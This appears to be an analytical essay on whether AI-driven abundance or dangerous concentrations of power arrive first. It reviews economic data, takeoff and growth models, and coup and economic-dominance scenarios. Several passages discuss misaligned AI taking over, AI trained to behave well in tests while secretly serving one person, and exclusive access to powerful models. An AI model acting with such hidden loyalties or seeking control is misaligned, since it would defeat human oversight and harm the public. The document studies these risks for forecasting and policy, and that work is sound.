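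To score each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019 and simulates what would have happened if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. A recent value above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild. If nothing had changed since 2010, each indicator would have a 20% chance of scoring mild or strong, so we would expect two or three of the 12 to do so. Five did, which would happen by chance only about 7% of the time if the indicators were independent.

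But the indicators overlap, and under this method an indicator that rose steadily from 2010 to 2019 and then only kept its gains could count as strong evidence of takeoff. Both strong results continue trends that began long ago. Labour's share of income is falling as capital's rises, but the tracker doesn't show that AI is the cause.

The figures for electronics are more informative about an industrial explosion. They measure the share of each dollar spent on a product that eventually pays for capital instead of labour, across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would make electronics without any paid human work, from the mine to the finished product. The share is flat or falling slightly, so American data show no sign that production is moving towards that point.

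### Abundance that output figures miss

Output figures could in principle miss a great deal of abundance, because statisticians calculate growth by weighting each product by its share of spending. If AI makes something extremely plentiful, people may spend only a small part of their income on it, and further increases in its output will then hardly affect measured growth.

A simple example with two goods shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an economy produces only food, and output grows by 2% a year. Then an advance lets machines do all the work and also makes a new medical treatment possible. People value every unit of treatment equally, but value extra food less the more of it they have. The well-being of someone with *x* units of food and *y* units of treatment is

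*u* = ln *x* + *y*.

When the advance arrives, each person has one unit of food, and an extra unit of food is worth as much as an extra unit of treatment and costs the same. Productivity then grows by 30% a year for both goods for 16 years. People put all the new capacity into treatment because they would value extra food less. At the end, each person has one unit of food and about 66 of treatment.

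Now suppose that productivity in food starts to double every year, while productivity in treatment stops growing. Each time the amount of food doubles, its price halves, and so does the value of an extra unit. People therefore buy twice as much food for the same money, and food stays at about 1/67 of all spending. Using last year's spending as weights, growth is

(1/67) × 100% + (66/67) × 0% ≈ 1.5%.

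The American method, which also uses this year's prices, would give about 1.1%. If nobody had invented the treatment, measured growth would have been 100%, even though everyone would have been worse off. After ten years of doubling, there is about a thousand times as much food, but measured output, growing at 1.5% a year, has risen by only 16%.

The example depends on specific assumptions about what people want, and it doesn't show that growth would be slow after full automation. Measured output also rises 67-fold before slowing, and it passes tenfold in about nine years. So output figures could badly understate later gains, but in this example they would still show abundance arriving.

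Free services are a more immediate problem. Suppose a family replaces a tutor who charges $1,000 a year with a free AI tutor. If statisticians treat the AI tutor as a separate product with a price of zero, measured spending on tutoring falls by $1,000, even if the child learns as much as before and the family has $1,000 to spend on something else. A price that falls but stays above zero has a similar effect. If the price of AI advice fell by 90% and people used five times as much, they would spend half as much on it, so its future growth would get less weight in the statistics.

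Nordhaus's list includes productivity gains that the standard accounts leave out. Stanford's tracker doesn't yet cover them, but the lab plans to add them using GDP-B, which counts the benefits people get from goods as well as what they pay. One way to estimate such benefits is to ask people what they would give up to keep a product. OpenAI asked its researchers something similar, and the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months.

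These omissions probably don't hide material abundance today. Building ten times as many houses, machines and hospitals would take a lot of energy, and American energy use is growing at its normal rate. Free tutoring and advice may make people considerably better off, but they don't provide food or shelter.

### Economic weight and political control

Economic figures are even less suited to detecting concentrated power, though they can show that AI companies are gaining economic weight. If an AI company's revenue kept growing about 4.5-fold a year, the recent pace by 80,000 Hours' figures, it would rise from 0.1% of world output to 1% in about 18 months. Hadshar's observation that no company earns as much as 1% of world output could soon be out of date.

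A large company may still have to obey courts, and its customers may be able to switch to a competitor. Its political power depends on whether officials can refuse its demands, whether a government could keep working without its systems, and who can shut those systems down.

A company can also gain power from a model before the model earns any revenue. METR learned of three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026 but hadn't released. A company can use an unreleased model for research, hacking or political strategy, so comparing companies by revenue wouldn't show which ones had a dangerous secret model.

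Capital's rising share of income means that owners receive a larger part of output, but it doesn't measure how many owners there are. The share would be the same whether millions of pension savers owned the machines or one person did. Economic inequality can make political control easier to obtain, but we would need evidence about governments, armies and companies' decisions to detect that control.

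### What the data rule out

The data most clearly suggest that material abundance is unlikely to arrive before highly capable AI. At ordinary growth rates, output per person would take many decades to rise tenfold, while METR's time horizons double several times a year.

The data are also evidence against the view that growth will speed up before AI contributes substantially to AI research. Agents already complete nearly half of the two- to four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them, while American productivity growth has not departed from its trend. This doesn't refute Erdil and Barnett's claim about *full* automation, because planning and judgement might prove so difficult that AI takes over most other jobs before it fully automates research.

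In 2026, AI improved rapidly at tasks whose results can be checked, while the economy had an ordinary year. Three possibilities still fit these data. AI could automate its own research and become far more capable before economic growth speeds up. AI progress and economic growth could speed up together over the next few years, once businesses have adapted. Or the effects could take decades, as Narayanan expects.

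A loss of control before growth speeds up would look more likely if AI began to choose good research directions and Google and OpenAI also reported a clear acceleration. Faster productivity growth and a rising capital share in electronics would suggest that the wider economy was catching up. If AI still couldn't reliably complete half an hour of real research work a few years from now, Narayanan's view would look much more plausible.

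The economic evidence will appear in public statistics, though with a delay. Most of the evidence about research is inside the companies, and Anthropic's redactions show that outsiders may see little of it. OpenAI has called for a legal requirement that AI companies measure and report how much AI is accelerating their research.

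## How do models put these events in order?

We can't tell from one year's figures how long AI will keep improving so much faster than the economy grows. Several groups have built models that estimate dates from assumptions about computing power, research and investment. Most estimate the timing of either AI's abilities or economic growth. To find out whether abundance or danger comes first, we would need both, plus the date when some person, group or AI takes lasting control.

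### From computing power to full automation

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. Davidson started at 20% because AI would already matter a great deal by then. The world economy produced about $100 trillion a year at market exchange rates, and about half of that paid for labour, so AI that did a fifth of the work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

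The model assumes that AI improves as developers put more *effective compute* into training it:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × calculations per dollar × dollars spent.

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms using it. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. The evidence for this number is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more increases of that size might be enough to get from a fifth of tasks to all of them, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest a factor of only about 100. Davidson considered any factor from 10 to 100,000,000 plausible.

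If people do all the research, covering a factor of 10,000 takes about 12 years in the model. But AI speeds up its own development by improving chips and algorithms and by enlarging the economy that pays for them, which cuts the time to about five years. Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. Among the runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median time was 2.9 years, and the middle 80% ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

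The median date for full automation was 2043. A separate *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045, with a takeoff lasting 3.6 years. Both dates now look late. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reports in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) that computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected, and that the same model with newer data gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The length of the takeoff is less sensitive to the inputs than the date is. When Davidson assumed that full automation needed about 100,000 times less computing power, the median date came almost ten years earlier, but the takeoff shortened only from 2.9 years to 1.7.

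The model also calculates how fast the world economy would be growing in the run-up to full automation. These are the medians.

| Time before AI could do all cognitive tasks | Time for world output to double |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 21 years |
| 5 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 year | 0.7 years |

If we join these points with a smooth curve, world output roughly quadruples over the nine years in the table. One more year at the final growth rate brings it to about ten times its starting level. Taken at face value, the model therefore implies that output reaches this level at about the time AI can do all cognitive work. Davidson believes AI would very likely be able to disempower humanity permanently by then if it wanted to, so wealth and danger would arrive at almost the same time. But the model assumes no delay in deploying AI, and Davidson warns that this makes its growth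 figures too high.

### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes two meanings of "takeoff". *Capability takeoff* is the speed at which AI's abilities improve, and *impact takeoff* is the speed at which AI changes the world. A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but regulation, caution and shortages of equipment could spread the impact over decades.

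The impact could also be the faster of the two. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation blocks almost all of AI's economic effects until a misaligned AI takes over by force.

Like Kokotajlo, Davidson expects the lags to be uneven, because AI research and chip production face fewer rules than most industries and don't have to win over wary customers. Davidson therefore expects the time between AI that *actually* adds $10 trillion a year to output and AI that could kill everyone to be many years shorter than the model implies, and "plausibly negative". If it is negative, AI will become that dangerous before it adds a tenth to world output. This is Davidson's judgement, not an output of the model, but few people who build these models have addressed the order of events so directly.

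The growth figures might also change too abruptly to be of much use. Christiano expected each doubling of world output to take about half as long as the one before. Davidson expected a couple of steps in which the doubling time fell by a factor of three or four, and gave more than a 20% chance to a step larger than eightfold. A step that large would cut a doubling time of 20 years to less than two and a half.

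### Why ability can run far ahead of growth

Suppose an economy consists of two tasks, designing houses and building them. Neither is much use without the other. The formula that combines research labour with computing power works here too, with a negative *ρ* because the two tasks are poor substitutes. Let *a* be the amount of building and *b* the amount of design, both measured relative to today. Davidson's best guess for the economy is *ρ* = −0.5, which makes output

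*Y* = 4 / (1/√*a* + 1/√*b*)².

Now suppose AI takes over design completely. Half of the workers used to be designers. If they all become builders, the amount of building doubles.

| Design work done by AI, relative to today | Output if designers stop working | Output if designers become builders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 2.3 times | 3.8 times |
| 100 times | 3.3 times | 6.1 times |
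| 1,000,000 times | 4.0 times | 8.0 times |
| Unlimited | 4 times | 8 times |

Between the third and fourth rows, the amount of design grows ten-thousandfold, but output rises by only about 30% if the designers have become builders. Tests of the AI would show spectacular progress even as the national accounts showed growth slowing because output was approaching a ceiling.

The ceiling disappears once AI can also build. If AI did 100 times as much building as people do today, on top of the million-fold increase in design, output would be nearly 400 times today's level. A real economy would run short of land and materials long before that, but the example still shows that a bottleneck delays the boom and makes it more sudden once AI can do the last tasks.

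With many tasks instead of two, the result depends on the share *x* that AI can do. Davidson calculates that output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*), because workers can concentrate on the remaining tasks. With unlimited AI labour and *ρ* = −0.5, the factor is 1/(1 − *x*)³. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by 4 to 64. By the same formulas, a tenfold rise requires AI to do between 54% and 90% of tasks.

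Economists have used the same idea to explain why earlier machines did not cause explosive growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either people or machines can do each task, and a task is automated when machines become productive enough to take it over. But the tasks complement one another, so slow progress on some limits growth even when others improve quickly. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* calls the slow tasks "weak links". A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive.

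Machines and buildings also limit output. In Davidson's model, unlimited AI that could do every cognitive task would raise output only about sixfold if the stock of physical capital stayed the same. The full report gives a figure of about fourfold. On either figure, a tenfold rise would require more physical capital, however capable the AI, which is why the robot doubling time matters so much.

A limit on output may not limit power as much. The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that a shortage of equipment could hold back technological progress while AI still gave whoever controlled it a huge military advantage. A takeover could also fail, for example if soldiers refused orders or data centres went unrepaired, but it depends on far fewer things than a tenfold increase in output does.

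### An economy with a benevolent planner

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds these bottlenecks into a model of the whole economy in which AI's success pays for more AI. Its equation for output is

*Y* = *A* · *T*^(1−*α*−*μ*) · *K*^*α* · *F*^*μ*.

*K* is the stock of machines and buildings, *F* is anything in fixed supply, such as land, and *A* is general productivity, which stays constant. *T* combines the work of people and AI across all tasks, with *ρ* below zero, so tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest. The exponents measure how much each input matters.

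The share of tasks AI can do rises with the effective compute used to train it. In the simplest case, where full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first automated task, each tenfold increase automates another quarter of all tasks. More automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for chips, research and machinery, which allow more automation.

Expanding quickly is expensive in the model. Adding capital *I* to a stock *K* costs *I* + *aI*²/2*K*, where *a* is roughly the time the stock would need to double without serious strain. If *a* is one year, doubling the stock within a year costs 50% more than adding the same capital slowly.

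Once AI can do every task, companies can add AI workers the way they add machines, and growth no longer depends on the human population. Land and other fixed inputs still slow growth a little. If *μ* were 0.1, a tenfold rise in output would need about 13 times as much labour and machinery.

The model might exaggerate growth because its equation doesn't limit what AI workers can produce with existing factories, whereas Davidson's model caps this at about six times today's output. It also treats manual and cognitive tasks alike, so it misses the lag between software and robots. On the other hand, it leaves out AI's effect on general research and productivity, which Epoch AI acknowledges could make its estimates too conservative. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update*, the median settings produce AI with general human-level abilities in 2034.

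The model's omission of politics is more serious for the question of order. A single benevolent planner makes every investment decision to maximise the consumption of one representative household. Epoch AI chose this design partly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies will compete. As a result, whatever the economy produces reaches everyone, so material abundance is always shared. The model can't represent a company that keeps its best system secret or uses that system against a government.

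### A model of AI research without the economy

The AI Futures Project's model has the opposite gap. It follows one AI company's progress towards superintelligence but leaves out general economic automation. It starts from METR's time horizons for coding tasks. The modellers choose the horizon at which AI could replace a company's entire coding staff, then estimate when AI will reach it. They allow for slower growth in computing power, for AI's help with research and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

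In the second stage, AI gains what the modellers call research taste, the ability to choose good directions and learn the right lessons from experiments. When its taste matches the best human researcher's, AI can do all the research by itself. An intelligence explosion follows if taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. Otherwise progress stalls until the company gets more chips.

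Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, used the model to estimate how long AI would take to get from automated coding to superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over ordinary professionals in virtually all cognitive tasks. The model gave a 26% chance that the transition would take less than a year and a 43% chance that it would take less than three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. Even if research alone did not produce an intelligence explosion, more chips and a larger economy might still lead to superintelligence within three years.

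The model's dates have moved a lot. In December 2025 its developers forecast full coding automation three to five years later than in their *AI 2027* work, mainly because they had changed how they modelled AI's help with research. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* describes a further shift towards shorter timelines later that year. The modellers say that many of their inputs are intuitive guesses and that nobody should trust the model completely. It is mainly useful for showing which guesses affect a forecast most.

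The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a policy scenario published in July 2026, covers economic growth as well as AI progress. Its supplements include a Takeoff Forecast and an Economic Growth Explorer, so readers can examine the two separately. In the scenario, an international deal delays superintelligence until 2040. The deal is a recommendation, but its effects are meant as predictions, so the order of events depends partly on policy.

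*AI 2040* also predicts that without a deal, even if companies manage to align their AIs, a tiny group, or possibly one person, would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. This is the team's judgement about power, and no equation in the forecasting model produces it.

### Two clocks that do not share a scale

Davidson's model can estimate when output will grow by 30% a year, but not when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or when a misaligned AI could kill everyone. Davidson thinks such events are plausibly correlated with things the model does estimate. RAND simulates the years from 2025 to 2045 and finds that embracing AI agents could raise annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. If that lasted the whole period, output in 2045 would be about twice what it would otherwise have been. RAND presents its scenarios as a range of economic outcomes, and none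 of them includes a coup.

We could try to order these events by combining a forecast of AI's abilities with a separate forecast of growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening but is unlikely to become an explosion in output. They call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a baseline. If AI automates coding in 2028 and the economy then grows at 5% a year, the world would be only about twice as rich in 2042, and very capable AI would have existed for much of that time.

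This combination shows how long people might be exposed to danger. It doesn't give the chance that somebody takes control during those years.

### A simple race between wealth and danger

The following model is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that AI has become capable enough to be dangerous, and that from then on there is a constant yearly hazard *h* of passing a point of no return. If abundance is *T* years away, the chance that it comes first is

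*P* = e^(−*hT*).

This example assumes that *h* is 5% a year, a number chosen for convenience but close to the rate of about 5.4% implied by Christiano's forecast of a 15% risk of losing control within three years. At 30% annual growth, output takes 8.8 years to rise tenfold, and abundance comes first with a probability of about 64%. If output doubles every year, as Binder calculates it could in a fully automated economy, the tenfold rise takes 3.3 years and the probability is about 85%.

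If dangerous AI exists for five years before growth speeds up, those probabilities fall to about 50% and 66%. The formula also doesn't describe what happens after the first event. If people lose control first, output might still rise tenfold, as it does in *AI 2027*, but they would no longer decide who received it.

Faster growth leaves less time for something to go wrong, but this doesn't reduce the total risk if the danger depends on how much the world changes rather than how long the change takes. For example, if each doubling of output carries a 5% chance of disaster, the chance of getting through a tenfold rise (3.32 doublings) is 0.95^3.32, or about 84%, whether the rise takes three years or a century.

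Speed could even be harmful, because institutions that can cope with one upheaval a decade might fail if they face one every year. Suppose a doubling carries a 5% risk when it takes a year, about 2.5% when it takes two years, and about 10% when it takes six months. The table shows the chance that abundance comes first under all three assumptions.

| Annual growth | Wait for a tenfold rise | Fixed danger per year | Fixed danger per doubling | Danger per doubling rises with speed |
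|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 52 years | 7% | 84% | 99% |
| 12.5% | 20 years | 38% | 84% | 97% |
| 30% | 8.8 years | 64% | 84% | 94% |
| 100% | 3.3 years | 85% | 84% | 84% |
| 300% (output doubles every six months) | 1.7 years | 92% | 84% | 71% |

The growth rates in the first four rows roughly match forecasts that Moll and Imas discuss: their own baseline, the 10 to 15% that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggested, the 30% in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, and the yearly doublings that some technologists expect. In the top row, the chance that abundance comes first ranges from 7% to 99%, depending only on how danger builds up. So two people could agree on every growth forecast and still disagree about whether faster growth is safer.

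### Does danger build up with time or with progress?

Some dangers build up over time even if AI makes no further progress. Once an AI exists that could help someone carry out a coup, each year is another chance for an ambitious official to try it, for a thief to steal the system, or for two governments to go to war by accident. A misaligned AI already in use can also wait for a good opportunity.

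Other dangers come with new systems. Each generation of AI might be the first that can deceive the people testing it, or the first that can run an army without human officers. If a generation turns out to be safe, using it for another year may add little risk. On this view, the danger depends on how many untested generations developers build.

But those are steps in AI ability, which come far more often than the doublings of output in the table. A better unit might be a tenfold increase in effective compute. If each increase carried a 5% risk, Davidson's 10,000-fold gap would carry a total risk of about 19%, however long developers took to cross it. If they then stopped making AI more capable, the years spent building houses and power stations would not add to this kind of risk.

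If AI kept improving, the number of years it took to reach abundance would matter. Suppose effective compute tripled every year. An economy growing at 30% a year would see about four tenfold increases in compute before it became ten times as rich, while one growing at 4.5% would see about 25. As long as AI improves steadily, a danger that comes with each new system behaves much like a yearly one.

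Faster building shortens the wait for abundance, and it reduces the total danger unless the building creates new risks. Faster AI research makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, which is worthwhile only if it brings abundance forward by more. With a 5% yearly hazard, if dangerous AI arrives five years earlier and abundance arrives no earlier, the chance that abundance comes first falls to about 78% of what it was. Davidson's uneven lags make that kind of speed-up quite likely.

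It seems most plausible that powerful AI carries some risk for each year it exists and additional risk with each new generation. Anyone modeling how long to wait before building more dangerous systems has to weigh these two risks against each other.

### When wealth and danger are connected

The calculations so far treat the yearly hazard and the growth rate as independent, but both depend on AI. Suppose that fast growth, with output doubling every year, and slower growth of 7.2% a year are equally likely. If the hazard is 5% a year either way, the chance that abundance comes first is about 52%. Now suppose that whatever makes growth fast also makes AI more dangerous, so that the hazard is 9% a year with fast growth and 1% with slow growth. The average hazard is still 5%, but the chance that abundance comes first rises to about 73%.

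This happens even though danger and speed now go together, because the fast world faces its high hazard for only 3.3 years, while the slow world, which has to wait 33 years, has become much safer. Swapping the hazards lowers the chance to about 51%. The average hazard and average growth rate therefore aren't enough to work out the odds.

Growth could also change the hazard directly. In an economy growing at 30% a year with a constant hazard of 5% a year, abundance comes first 64% of the time. If the hazard starts at 5% but halves each time output doubles, perhaps because richer societies spend more on security, that rises to about 84%. If the hazard instead doubles each time output doubles, because the new robots make a ruler or an AI less dependent on people, it falls to about 18%.

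None of the main models includes this connection, yet including it changes the answer more than tripling the growth rate does. There is a good case that the hazard rises at first, because extra money for security helps only if people choose to spend it and have time to do so.

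## How could a small group take power before the transition is complete?

Some ways of taking lasting control require machines to run more of the economy than others do. A general planning a coup needs obedient forces, which could exist while average incomes are still close to today's. A country that hopes to outproduce everyone else needs machines that build machines, so it must wait until the economic transition is well under way.

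### Coups with fewer accomplices

Anyone who wants to seize a government today needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay orders, and any member of the plot can expose it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) describes how AI could do these people's work, so a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

A plot is easier to keep secret when it needs fewer accomplices. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each accomplice has a 2% chance of exposing the plot. If the plot takes 100 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If AI does the work of 95 of them, the chance rises to about 90%. The need for so many people to cooperate may help explain why, as Hadshar notes, mature democracies almost never have coups.

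Coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions, or a few thousand soldiers, because they persuaded other forces not to intervene. A coup would therefore require far fewer machines than the billions of robots needed to match the world's workforce.

A president could order engineers to train military AI to obey the president personally instead of the law. This would work only once machines had replaced so many soldiers that the remaining troops couldn't stop them, but that could happen while farms, factories and offices still ran on human labour. Engineers could prevent such a coup by training the systems to refuse illegal orders, and a legislature could require that human troops keep the most important posts.

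A company executive or a foreign government would have to work in secret. Engineers may learn to build AI that behaves as intended in every test but secretly serves one person. If that AI helped develop later systems, it could give them the same loyalty. An army might then buy a disloyal system years after the original tampering, so the decisive act could come long before machines replaced any soldiers. Independent audits and tighter security inside AI companies would make such tampering harder. They would help least if one company's AI were much more sophisticated than the tools everyone else had for inspecting it.

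Someone with a large lead in hacking could also break into many military systems at once, to use them or switch them off. This threat grows as armies replace soldiers with machines that can be hacked.

### Exclusive access to the best AI

A group with far better AI than everyone else might be able to take power without an automated army. It could use the AI to plan strategy, persuade officials to hand over power or design weapons in secret. Hadshar admits that this sounds like science fiction, but some people think a big enough intelligence explosion would make it possible. The group would need to automate AI research and control a great many chips, but almost nothing else in the economy would have to change first.

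Exclusive access could begin as a sensible precaution. A developer has a reason to keep a model that is good at hacking from the public, and company leaders or officials can then ask for sole use of it, citing security or productivity. *The coup that arrived early* argues that this has already happened with Glasswing, in which a small coalition of organisations controls access to capabilities that could help with a coup. The essay accepts that the coalition's intentions seem genuine, but argues that exclusive access is risky regardless of intent.

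This seems right about the direction of the risk but seems to overstate its present size. Several organisations that share a model can watch one another, and misuse by one would stay hidden only if all the others kept silent. A single executive with a secret model has no partners who could expose misuse. Hadshar suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe and otherwise giving them to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and outside auditors. Legislators would then at least have comparable tools if an official used AI against them.

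Plotters might also try to stop people from understanding what was happening. A company could sell AI advisers trained to slightly favour its interests, or run a separate lobbying campaign for every member of Congress, offering each one money and expert help with re-election. This could work without robots, as long as people relied on AI advice. Hadshar doubts that it would be enough by itself to concentrate power, and thinks people's defences against manipulation may already be quite good. It would be more dangerous if it hid another attempt to take power.

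None of these methods requires the world to become richer first.

Even a successful coup would leave a lot of power outside the new rulers' control, since other states would have armies, money and AI of their own. The new rulers would also have to trust the AI that put them in power. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a person who attempts such a coup makes it very easy for misaligned AI to take over instead, since the plotter can't readily use humans to keep the AI in check. That risk might deter only a few plotters, because people who attempt coups are seldom cautious.

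### How a head start becomes a majority

The economic methods need far more automation. The simplest is to get a head start. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a country that starts two years early has four times the production of an otherwise equal rival. At today's pace of one doubling in about 25 years, the same head start gives it only 6% more.

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If its output doubled every year while everyone else's stood still, its share would reach 40% after one year, 57% after two and 73% after three. If other countries' output then began doubling every year too, the American share would stay at 73%.

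It would grow if larger economies also grew faster. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress explores this possibility. Once machines do all the work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so its growth rate may rise as it gets bigger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

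*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time in years and *k* sets the pace. The annual growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output. In the table, one country begins with 60% of world output and grows by 10% a year at first. Everyone else forms a single bloc that begins with 40% and grows by 6.7%. World output starts at 1.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
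|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 67% |
| 8 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 78% |
| 9 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 86% |
| 9.5 | 12 | 1.1 | 92% |
| 9.9 | 60 | 1.2 | 98% |

World output, and so average output per person, passes ten times its starting level after about 9.3 years. At that point the leader has 89% of the output, and everyone else has only 2.6 times as much as before. The others would reach ten times their starting level about four years later, if the leader let them.

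The last row should not be taken literally, because by then the leader's output would double every 18 days, and the equation makes output infinite in year 10. Forethought thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. Without that acceleration, the leader's majority would not grow into near-total dominance.

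However, a country might not need 98% of output to dominate militarily. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, raises the possibility that having twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year technological lead. The comparison makes sense because countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, but it holds only if the richer country's extra output comes from better technology. A country that has built twice as many of the same factories can make more weapons, but not more advanced ones.

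### Trade, imitation and threats

Trade among other countries makes it harder for one country to outgrow the world. If the United States has 25% of world output and the countries with the other 75% trade freely with one another, they together form the larger economy, and in Forethought's equation the larger economy pulls ahead. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have that much, and the United States alone could reach it through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise from 25% to about 73%.

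No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require specialised steps in many countries, and if the United States lost access to the Dutch company ASML, it would have to rediscover how to build ASML's chipmaking machines. Forethought suggests that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leading country would still keep its share of world output, and it could recover quickly if its economy then doubled every year. It could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

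Imitation is a more serious obstacle, and the one Forethought is most uncertain about. Others can copy technologies that the leader had to discover. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a chart of how performance rose with computing power, made similar systems much easier to build. Competitors can also buy access to an AI and train another on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

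The leader would also have strong reasons to share its AI. At first, American AI companies would have an enormous supply of mental labour but only a minority of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers, so they would earn the most by selling their AI abroad. An American AI might teach German workers to build robots in existing German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there. If several AI companies competed for German customers, the German firms might keep most of the profit. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made Americans richer.

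One reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected much less imitation. The reader argued that once AI does the research, no human employee will know the secrets, so rivals won't be able to bribe staff or plant a human spy. This is a good reason to expect fewer leaks from laboratories, but a weaker reason to expect less copying from products that the leader sells. The reader also thought even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, in the intelligence explosion, and if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. However, a small nation would find it especially hard to survive an embargo.

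Members of a dominant bloc might also worry about being left behind later themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

Finally, countries that were falling behind could fight while they still had a chance. Forethought excludes military responses from its analysis, but a nuclear power that saw itself falling behind might threaten war long before its rival reached 90% of world output. That threat might stop the leader or lead to catastrophe.

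Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent imitation. It considers two ways this might happen. The United States and its allies might extend their existing restrictions on chip exports to leave authoritarian countries behind. Power would then remain spread across many voters and parliaments, at least initially. Alternatively, a small group might first use obedient AI to seize the American government, then block the trades that would help other countries catch up. In that case, the coup would do most of the harm, and the economic dominance would extend it abroad.

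### When a lead feeds itself

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study published by RAND, asks whether a lead can grow without an intelligence explosion. Sytsma's model tracks a leader and a follower. Write *x* for the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and *z* for its advantage in how widely it uses AI, both on a logarithmic scale, so that when *x* doubles, a twofold lead becomes fourfold. With plenty of hardware and no new outside advantages, the model reduces to

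yearly change in *x* = −*ax* + *βz*

yearly change in *z* = *ρx* − *bz*.

Here *a* is how fast the follower catches up in quality by copying, and *b* is how fast the leader's advantage in use fades. Wide use of AI generates experience that improves it, at a rate *β*, and better AI encourages wider use, at a rate *ρ*. The lead grows by itself if *βρ* is greater than *ab*.

Suppose *a* is 0.15 and *b* is 0.2, both within Sytsma's ranges. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, the lead fades. If they are both 0.2, the lead grows, but *x* and *z* take about 26 years to double. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.5, *x* and *z* double in about two years. So a lead can be self-reinforcing in theory but still grow too slowly to be decisive during a short transition.

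A shortage of chips and electricity does not necessarily help the follower, because the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, which lets it use more AI and learn more from it. In Sytsma's model, slow investment only delays the outcome.

We can't use the model to estimate how likely a runaway lead is, because nobody has measured *β* or *ρ* for advanced AI. Sytsma therefore lets each take any value from 0 to 1 with equal probability. With the values of *a* and *b* above, about 86% of random choices would produce a growing lead, but that figure mostly reflects how wide the ranges are. Sytsma describes lasting dominance as a robust possibility but not inevitable, and distinguishes being able to dominate from wanting to.

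Sytsma finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying harder later. Early action can delay or prevent a lead built on experience and investment, but intervention generally has little effect on a lead built on an intelligence explosion once that lead is established.

### One company against the world

A company would find it much harder than a country to take power. In a scenario Forethought describes, the company would be first to automate AI research, then protect its monopoly by buying most of the world's chips, lobbying for favourable rules or even sabotaging its rivals. It would then have nearly all of the world's high-quality mental labour but would still need factories and machines.

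The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If its capital doubled every month, nine doublings would give it $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined. If its capital doubled once a year, it would need more than eight and a half years to overtake everyone else, even if nobody else built anything.

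Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first robot doubling would take about a year, so the monthly figure would require an enormous technological leap. Forethought called this outcome unlikely but "strikingly plausible". It later judged the outcome somewhat more plausible, because AI at the end of a software-only intelligence explosion would be far better at designing factories than the first human-level AI.

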